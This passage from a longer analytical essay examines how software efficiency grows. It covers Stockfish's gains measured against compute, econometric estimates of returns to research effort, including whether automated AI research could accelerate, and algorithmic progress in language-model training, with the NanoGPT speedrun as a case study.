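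Even over three years, some of the progress therefore depends on how much computing power is available. This is consistent with Hippke's finding that Stockfish 8's advantage shrinks on very slow machines. It is also consistent with a test in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a much larger neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a slow processor without a GPU.

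But much of the improvement remains when engines search very few positions. According to Laskos, Stockfish searching 1,000 positions per move is about as strong as Mephisto Roma, which probably searched hundreds of thousands. Hippke's figures suggest that Stockfish 8 would need closer to 6,000. Either way, Stockfish matches Mephisto Roma with tens or hundreds of times fewer positions, even though hardly anyone now writes engines for such small searches.

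One reason may be how developers test their engines. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, a TalkChess user argues that fast computers let developers tune engines in extremely short games. Such a game involves about as much searching as a normal-speed game on a twenty-year-old machine, so the tuning also suits old hardware. If that is right, developers can adapt an engine well to a slow computer they never used, but they need fast computers to do it.

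Several replies to Christiano mentioned memory, because modern engines use large hash tables and Hippke had reduced the speed but not the memory. Hash table size has a modest effect. Cutting Stockfish 15.1's hash table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered its rating by 48 points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 MB to 1 MB lowered it by 95 points in four-minute games. The neural network, NNUE, is a bigger obstacle, since according to one commenter it needs more memory than a 1997 PC had.

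Another reply objected that the strongest programs now depend on neural networks that nobody could have trained on old hardware. Christiano had asked for such knowledge to be left out. Endgame tables are easy to remove and hardly matter. They added about 16 points to Stockfish before NNUE, and in a newer copy of *Useful data* they add nothing measurable to version 17.1. The network, however, cannot be left out. Stockfish's developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The gains since 2020 therefore include an unknown contribution from the hardware that produced this training data.

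### Turning Elo points into compute

Most records of chess progress are in Elo points, and converting them into a speed-up factor requires a value for each doubling of compute. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, convert Stockfish's rating gains with the formula

speed-up factor = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

This means that each doubling of compute adds 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99, points. A gain of 400 points is then equivalent to about 16 times the compute, or 256 times if each doubling adds 50 points.

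The value of 99 appears to come from measurements of very small speed-ups. In *Useful data*, an engine that runs 1 percent faster gains 1.43 points in one-minute games, which corresponds to 99 points per doubling if the slope stays constant. The developers recommend the 1.43-point figure only for speed-ups below about 5 percent. When they gave Stockfish eight times as long, it gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

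| Points per doubling | Where the value comes from | Speed-up factor for 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | very small speed-ups, as used by Erdil and colleagues | 16 |
| 73 | Stockfish with eight times the thinking time | 45 |
| 50 | within the range Grace cites for adding machines | 256 |
| 24 | Hippke's Stockfish 8 at its fastest settings | about 90,000 |

Erdil and colleagues calculate that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. If each doubling of compute is assumed to add 50 rating points, the same ratings would imply more than twice that rate. The assumed gain per doubling also affects their estimate of the returns to research effort.

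The rating gain from each doubling of computation depends on the engine and its speed. In Hippke's table, the gain falls by a factor of nine from the slowest setting to the fastest. In a similar experiment, Houdini 3's gain fell below 70 points per doubling only beyond 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's did so at around 1 million.

Measured rating gains also depend on the opponent. A new version tends to do especially well against its own predecessor, probably because the two play alike and the new one exploits the weaknesses that its developers fixed. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who also develops engines, reports in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* that rating gaps on the usual lists shrink by about a third when the opponent is Leela. This inflation doesn't distort the speed-up estimate if the value of a doubling comes from the same kind of match, but it does if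 the two come from different kinds. For example, the 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in self-play would give a speed-up factor of about 500 at the customary 70 points per doubling, while Hippke's direct test gave 32.

Draws have the opposite effect on the figures. Strong engines rarely lose from a balanced position, so even a better engine seldom beats them. The Chessprogramming wiki describes an experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller repeatedly doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo and played 3,000 games at each step. In *Doubling of time control* (2016), Laskos interprets the trend as approaching a level where every game is a draw and another doubling brings no gain.

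To get decisive games, testers start from unbalanced openings and play each one twice, so that each engine gets the better side once. The choice of openings has a large effect on the rating gap. In the one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings and by 72 points from more balanced ones. It won 85 percent of the game pairs from the unbalanced openings and 38 percent from the more balanced ones, and lost fewer than 1 percent in both tests.

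The 164-point and 72-point leads are for the same engines at the same speed, and the older engine needs about 16 times as much thinking time to match the newer one whichever openings the testers use. At 99 points per doubling, however, 164 points would convert to a factor of about 3 and 72 points to less than 2. Giving the weaker engine extra time is therefore a much better measure than converting a rating gap.

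### How volunteers test each change

Stockfish's developers measure such small differences with Fishtest, a testing system that Gary Linscott wrote and that runs on volunteers' computers. When a programmer proposes a change, Fishtest plays the modified engine against the current one, first in very fast games and then in longer ones. Each test stops once there is strong evidence that the change helps or that it doesn't. A change worth about one Elo point has roughly an even chance of passing the longer test.

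Detecting a difference of one Elo point takes many games. A one-Elo advantage adds about 14 points to an engine's score over 10,000 games, and if half the games are draws, luck typically shifts that score by about 35. Stockfish's developers say an accurate comparison usually needs tens of thousands of games. A test of 100,000 one-minute games takes roughly 5,000 hours of processor time, though Fishtest can spread the work over tens of thousands of cores.

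Earlier developers had nothing like this. In the thread with the Swedish ratings, Schröder credits the method to Christophe Theron, author of Chess Tiger, who played 800 games a day on two 90 MHz Pentiums. Theron could probably detect an improvement of about 20 points, but not a one-point improvement. Schröder says even this amount of testing kept Theron ahead of the competition for about two years.

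Fishtest has made it worthwhile to look for improvements that earlier programmers could not have distinguished from luck. Hardware clearly helped here to produce software that runs well on any machine. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of tests per day grew by 23 percent a year. If the amount of compute were frozen, that growth would end, and extra programmers would only lengthen the queue of tests unless they proposed better changes.

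### Recent releases

Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, gained up to 20 points on its predecessor. The table shows the developers' figures for the main releases, all from matches between versions of Stockfish.

| Release | Date | Gain over the previous main release | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 10 |
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 14 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | 14 |
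| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | 7 |

Gains per year fell from about 45 points to 33, then rose to more than 70 with Stockfish 19. Single ideas partly explain these swings. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), a tester says nine months had passed without real progress before the developers added network inputs that describe which pieces are under threat. Another tester, Stefan Pohl, expected a few more small gains and then another stall. Stockfish 19 replaced some of those inputs with ones that describe pairs of pawns and gained another 44 points.

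Outside ratings give a gloomier picture up to Stockfish 18. Computer Chess Index uses balanced openings and one type of Intel processor throughout.

| Versions compared | Years between them | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | 3.2 | +126 | +104 | +131 |
| 11 to 12 (NNUE added) | 0.6 | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 15 | 1.6 | +135 | +117 | +69 |
| 15 to 18 | 3.8 | +92 | +22 | +66 |

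In the fastest games, the yearly gain fell from about 83 points between versions 12 and 15 to 24 between versions 15 and 18. Another outside tester, SCCT (2026), found a difference of only three points between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 in games from strong openings, and about 73 percent of the leading engine's games were draws.

Ratings like these are a poor measure of how much computation the newer versions save. In very fast games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17, released little more than three years later. That is a doubling of efficiency every 15 months, compared with every 19 months in fast games between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Measured by compute, progress had sped up slightly by 2024, while the outside ratings were flattening.

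The efficiency gains of the 2026 releases can only be estimated roughly. In one-minute games from unbalanced openings, the 164 points between versions 14 and 17 were worth about four doublings of thinking time, or 41 points per doubling. At that rate, Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 each needed a little under half the thinking time of the previous version to play equally well. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 11 months between September 2024 and September 2026, compared with every 10 months between versions 14 and 17. This slowdown is too small to be meaningful, because the developers give their gains as "up to" a figure and the value of a doubling may have changed. A direct test would be to give Stockfish 17 about four and a half times as long as Stockfish 19 and see whether they draw level.

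## Statistical estimates of how research effort turns into software gains

Matches between old and new versions of Stockfish show how quickly the engine improved, but not how much faster it would have improved with a hundred times the research effort. Predicting that requires an equation linking research effort to efficiency growth. Researchers at Epoch AI have taken an existing one from economics and fitted it to chess engines, SAT solvers, linear programming and several areas of AI.

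### The Jones equation and its threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is the current research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress at half the pace once efficiency has doubled.

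The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If efficiency (A) grows at a constant rate, the fall in A^(−β) must cancel the rise in E^λ, where E is effort. Then β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If r is 0.5, effort that grows 10 percent a year sustains efficiency growth of 5 percent a year. If effort had been 1 percent higher throughout a field's history, efficiency would eventually be r percent higher.

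Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why r = 1 is a threshold. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, so E = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, the exponent λ − β is positive, and the growth rate rises with efficiency. Each doubling takes a constant fraction less time than the last, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date. Real software would reach some limit first, and r would fall below 1 as it got close. If r equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but at a falling rate.

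The ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly growth speeds up or slows down. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each tenfold gain in efficiency slows growth by 21 percent. With λ = 4 and β = 5, r is also 0.8, but each tenfold gain slows growth by 90 percent.

### Stockfish, the best-measured case

Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2024. They measured A by converting the engine's Elo gains into efficiency, which gave 255 data points. They measured E by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the volunteers' testing system.

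Few fields have data this detailed. If effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, every pair of λ and β with the same ratio fits about equally well, but the number of Stockfish tests rose and fell enough to estimate the two separately. The analysis also had to allow for sudden jumps in efficiency, because the switch to a neural network in 2020 caused one.

The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error above the estimate, so the data do not rule out an r above 1.

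With these exponents, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress about sixfold at first, since 100^0.39 is about 6. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its original rate once efficiency has risen 45-fold. Starting from growth of 55 percent a year, Stockfish's average, that 45-fold gain would take about 4 years with the extra effort and 24 years without it.

If effort instead rises in proportion to efficiency, as in the scenario with automated researchers, each tenfold gain slows growth by only about 18 percent. With growth starting at 55 percent a year, efficiency would rise about 42-fold in ten years, compared with 80-fold at a constant rate.

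Dividing annual efficiency growth (55 percent) by annual growth in tests (23 percent) gives a very different estimate, r = 2.4, but this simpler method is reliable only when efficiency growth has settled at the rate that growth in effort can sustain. According to the fitted equation, tests growing 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. The rest of the 55 percent would be temporary, arising because a young project has many easy improvements left.

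If so, Stockfish's progress should have slowed. But in the matches with unequal thinking time, efficiency rose slightly faster after 2021 than before. Either effort grew much faster in the later years or the fitted exponents are too pessimistic.

### How far the chess estimate can be trusted

The standard error of 0.15 leaves out a larger uncertainty about how many Elo points a doubling of compute is worth. Erdil and colleagues used a conversion equivalent to 99 points. If the true value were half that, efficiency would have grown twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, which would halve β, leave λ unchanged and double r. The table applies the same scaling to the values found in different chess tests.

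| Points per doubling | Where the value comes from | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13, fast games | 0.65 |
| 99 | very small speed-ups, as in the published estimate | 0.83 |
| 73 | Stockfish with eight times the thinking time | 1.1 |
| 50 | within the range Grace cites for adding machines | 1.6 |
| 41 | Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, one-minute games | 2.0 |

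No row is right for the whole period, and the estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, so the chess data cannot show which side r is on.

The measure of effort is also a problem because it combines research labour with experiment compute. Each Fishtest test needs a programmer's idea and a large amount of processor time, and λ measures the gain from having more of both. Even in this case, which is the best measured, λ therefore can't be used to estimate what a hundred times as many programmers would achieve with the same computers.

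Effort, counted this way, also would not rise with efficiency on frozen hardware. Test games last a fixed number of seconds, so a more efficient engine plays better games but not more of them. With the number of tests held constant, only β matters, and each tenfold gain in efficiency slows growth by two thirds instead of 18 percent. Over ten years, efficiency would rise about 11-fold instead of 42-fold. Developers could reduce this slowdown by shortening the games or proposing better changes, but the equation has no term for the quality of a test.

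It is also uncertain whether effort caused the progress. Volunteers may lend more computers when the engine is improving quickly, which would make effort look more productive than it is. Developers may also work harder when progress stalls, which would make effort look less productive than it is. Economists usually handle this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none with enough data.

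They did find that a model in which effort has no influence fits significantly worse than one that includes it (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data, the one with effort gave the remaining 20 percent a probability about 16 times as high as the other did. This is evidence of a connection, but they consider it weak enough that a different set-up could overturn it.

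For the US economy, they estimated r at about 0.25, using productivity and research spending from 1948 to 2014. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, had put it at about 0.32. But productivity and research spending rose together so closely that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The data could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The low value is often contrasted with the higher ones for software, but it is meaningful only if one already believes that this measure of research drives growth.

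### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in each field, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a program is more efficient if it needs less practice to reach a given score in Atari video games.

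| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | r (median) | 90 percent range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |

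One growth rate cannot determine the several unknowns in the equation, so the analysis started from assumptions about which values were plausible and used the growth rate to narrow them. The starting range for r was wide, from 0.03 to 38. A less visible assumption affected the results more, namely that efficiency and effort were most likely to have grown together at steady rates. Division is correct under those conditions, so the medians are unsurprisingly close to the results of division. In chess, the one field where better data allowed a check, division gave a value almost three times too high. If it were too high by the same factor in these four fields, only the value for SAT would remain above 1.

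The SAT figure has the weakest basis because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time instead of measuring it. They combined the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in speed every two years with the abstract of the time-leap study, where Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But Fichte and colleagues compared numbers of solved problems, which do not convert directly into speed-up factors. The rule of thumb also implies a thousandfold improvement in twenty years, whereas Koch and colleagues measured a hardware gain of only about 20-fold for optimization code, a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT solvers gained about as much from new hardware, and software only matched that gain, division would give r = 1.8 instead of 4.2. The true value could be higher, since software may have contributed more than hardware.

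For linear programming, the growth rate comes from a measurement, the ninefold speed-up that Koch and colleagues found. But the estimate of r depends on which problem is chosen. The same study found a 50-fold speed-up for integer programming, and dividing the growth rates would give r = 2.7 if the number of researchers grew at the same rate. With Bixby's average for linear programming between 1988 and 2004, r would be almost 7.

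Author counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort. The figures in the table imply that the number of SAT authors grew about 9 percent a year, while the number in computer vision grew nearly 90 percent. This is why SAT has the highest r even though vision software improved much faster. But the vision count included only papers that also concerned deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which was a small field in 2012. A broader count would have started from a larger base and grown more slowly, giving vision a higher r. Author counts also give a theorist who never writes a solver the same weight as the developer of a competition winner.

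The threshold of 1 also has a clear meaning only for some kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI notes that the argument requires software that runs AI researchers on less computation. The vision data measure how much computation training needs, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice it needs. Reducing either doesn't directly increase the number of researchers a chip can run. SAT, LP and chess software does run on less computation than before, but it doesn't do general research. For these reasons, and because the chess data are better, Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four and doesn't consider the evidence strong enough to predict runaway growth from software alone.

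### Estimates for language models

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to language models and produced new estimates for vision and reinforcement learning, using published papers to measure effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 3.2. The other two ranges, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values well below 1.

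The individual exponents behind these ratios are hard to believe. The average λ is 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic but hope the ratio is more reliable than the exponents. Their counts also miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research.

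They therefore tried a second measure, the staff and computing power of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. In continuous growth rates, compute grew at 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. Efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold. To combine the two inputs they weighted compute at 0.67, roughly its share of the research budget, and staff at 0.33:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

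The weights assume that a company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input brings the same benefit. The calculation also omits outside research, which OpenAI relies on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

This measure can also be used to estimate the effect of freezing compute. Suppose research effort is compute^0.67 × labour^0.33. If compute is fixed and labour grows in proportion to efficiency, A, effort grows as A^0.33. Progress then accelerates only if 0.33 × r exceeds 1, so r must be above 3. Multiplying by 0.33 lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs to about 0.3. The top of the language-model range barely exceeds 1, at 1.07.

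That adjustment relies on an assumption, not a measurement, of how well labour can replace experiments. If some experiments are indispensable, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and no value of r is high enough to produce acceleration. If careful thought can replace most experiments, the penalty shrinks as labour grows. The adjustment still shows that an r slightly above 1, estimated while labour and compute were both growing, is weak evidence that progress would accelerate with compute frozen.

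### Newer figures and proposed experiments

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 put the ratio for AI research close to 1. In September, Cunningham and colleagues set it at exactly 1, because they took both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to be tripling every year. In October, Tadepalli estimated the returns for efficiency, meaning running automated researchers with less compute, at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's estimate for capability was 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure measures how quickly progress raises the limit on research output set by tasks AI cannot yet do.

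Both papers divide growth rates, the method that failed for Stockfish. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues collected rates of efficiency growth from earlier work, and these differ widely. The table keeps their assumption that research inputs triple each year and changes only the growth in efficiency. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text.

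| What the efficiency estimate covers | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier average | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The first two rows matter most if the compute stock is frozen, because gains that depend on growing scale would then stop. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason to expect existing estimates of r to be too high. They also say the estimates may be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as further training and better use of tools. They add that the estimates may be too low if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, because gains in capability would then add more to research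 effort than a count of researchers would show.

Research effort is at least as hard to measure as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. That spending is now changing rapidly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and a calculation that assumes steady growth cannot account for such a jump.

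The equation may also fail when effort grows that fast. Economists developed it for economies in which research grows a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

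Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the same records would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better training data, which the equation does not include as an input.

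Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, with AI systems replacing some of the human researchers to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would address the separate effects of labour and compute, which cannot be distinguished using Fishtest's records. Most researchers may remain unable to run the most informative experiments, because checking that an improvement works at the scale of the largest models requires a training run of that size.

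## Machine learning: how much of the gain remains at a fixed scale of compute

Small training runs can show whether an improvement's benefit grows with scale, though they cannot prove that it works in the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in language models by comparing designs from different years over a range of compute budgets. Separately, volunteers have spent two years speeding up the training of one small model on one type of machine. Both sets of results suggest that software progress at a fixed scale is much slower than the usual estimates for AI.

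### Two ways to measure training efficiency

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown used the simpler method for image recognition, measuring the least computation any model needed to reach a fixed score. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Erdil and colleagues used an efficiency doubling time of nine months for 2012 to 2022.

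This method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models. The equation predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the date, and the effect of the date counts as software progress. In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied this method to hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

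That estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions. It treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, although those with the most compute may also have the best methods. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could distort the result badly, and one of the original researchers accepts in Epoch AI's review that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, the assumption Gundlach and colleagues tested.

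### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual innovations. They replaced one component at a time with an older one in a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, or error in predicting the next word.

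| Newer component | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.9-fold |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.7- to 1.9-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.4-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function | 1.2-fold |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05-fold |

Papers that introduced an innovation tended to report larger gains than these experiments or later comparisons by other researchers.

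Multiplying the separate gains also exaggerates the total. For four of the changes, multiplication gives a 3.4-fold reduction in compute, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old component in an otherwise modern model therefore overstates the new component's benefit.

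The tested innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain at this scale. According to published results, other innovations added less than another tenfold. The most important of these was the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word and gave roughly a twofold gain. The combined gain was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

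The missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. They compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the type of network that preceded them. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory, while a Transformer can compare each word directly with the earlier ones. For each design, they fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

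where C is the number of operations used in training. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

With 10¹⁵ operations, a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 1.9 + 86.2 × (10¹⁵)^(−0.093), or 5.37. The LSTM's formula gives 6.2 × 10¹⁵ operations for the same loss, about 6 times as many. The next table repeats the calculation at larger scales.

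| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.37 | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 2.49 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | about 10,400 |

The factor grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so a thousand times more compute makes it about 15 times larger. The exponents of the 2017 and modern Transformers are much closer to each other. Taken literally, they imply that the modern version's advantage only slightly more than doubles between 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10²³ operations.

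The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting the rule developers used to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. The rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, called for a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data when compute grew 100-fold. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. The correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 9 at 2 × 10²³, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula.

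Gundlach and colleagues then combined these gains along the historical growth in compute. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with scale-dependent changes contributing a factor of 2,700 and the other changes the remaining factor of 2.6. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives the total as 6,930, but a newer version of the paper lowers it to 3,360.

Both totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, so only the first row of the speed-up table lies within the tested range. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

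The evidence is therefore stronger that the gain grows with scale than for any particular size of the gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the estimates imply a 21,400-fold rise in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 at the scale of the largest models in the data, but only a 155-fold rise at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 91 in the 155-fold rise, which leaves less than a factor of two for everything else.

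Mixture-of-experts designs may add more than the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues counted. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a detailed record of software progress on fixed hardware. Entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss reaches 3.28 on a sample of web text, and the fastest program wins. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the contest's page, entrants may change the model, the optimizer and the code, but not the training text. They must also repeat the run often enough to show that the program reaches the target reliably.

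The model in the main contest has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The starting program, a 2024 reproduction of that model by Andrej Karpathy and other developers, took 45 minutes.

| Date | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | starting program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | rotary encoding, better learning rate |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 min | the Muon optimizer |
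| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 min | improvements to Muon, several modern components |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 min | extra connections between layers, among other changes |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 min | faster attention code, longer stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | many smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | many smaller changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 min | work by an automated research system |

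Progress was uneven. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds soon afterwards, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. Wang (2026) reports a June 2026 record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7, which makes the program about 35 times as fast as the original. Recursive, the company behind that record, describes its system in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

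Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, used Claude to help classify the first 77 records, which had made training 31 times faster. Imported techniques sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0 and new inventions by 1.6, and these factors multiply. Inventions became more common as the backlog of existing ideas shrank. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, rested on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

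Like CPLEX in 1998, the speedrun program improved quickly because it was catching up with published research, so its annual rate of improvement depends on the start date chosen. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The lower figure is a better guide to how quickly the field produced the ideas.

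Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, while better use of the hardware added only a factor of 1.1. The starting program was already well optimized for GPUs. By early 2025, the record program needed 0.73 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), down from 10 billion for the original.

Some of the gains carry over to larger models. The organizers scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters and spent $233 to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, a smaller gain than in the small contest, where the same program was about 3.5 times as fast as the original. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger models, adopted Muon. But the organizers expect other tricks to fail at larger scales, particularly those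 that impose extra structure on the network.

Gundlach found no strongly scale-dependent innovation among the records. The contest may be a poor place to look for one, since a method that helps only large models would never set a record there. Entrants can also set records with settings that suit only the contest's model.

Experiments in the contest are also cheap. Karpathy's figures for a similar machine imply a price of about $24 an hour for the eight GPUs, so a 77-second run costs about 50 cents, not counting preparation. Contestants can make 200 full-scale test runs for about $100, but that many full-scale runs would be impossible for the largest models.

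Human labour remains the larger expense. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1 percent improvement required very roughly $2,500 of it. Halving the time would take about 69 such steps, or $170,000 if the price stayed constant. The price would probably rise as ideas ran out, but automated researchers could plausibly remove the bottleneck of human labour. The contest is already a common test for them. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest for optimizers.

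### Better data and training after pretraining

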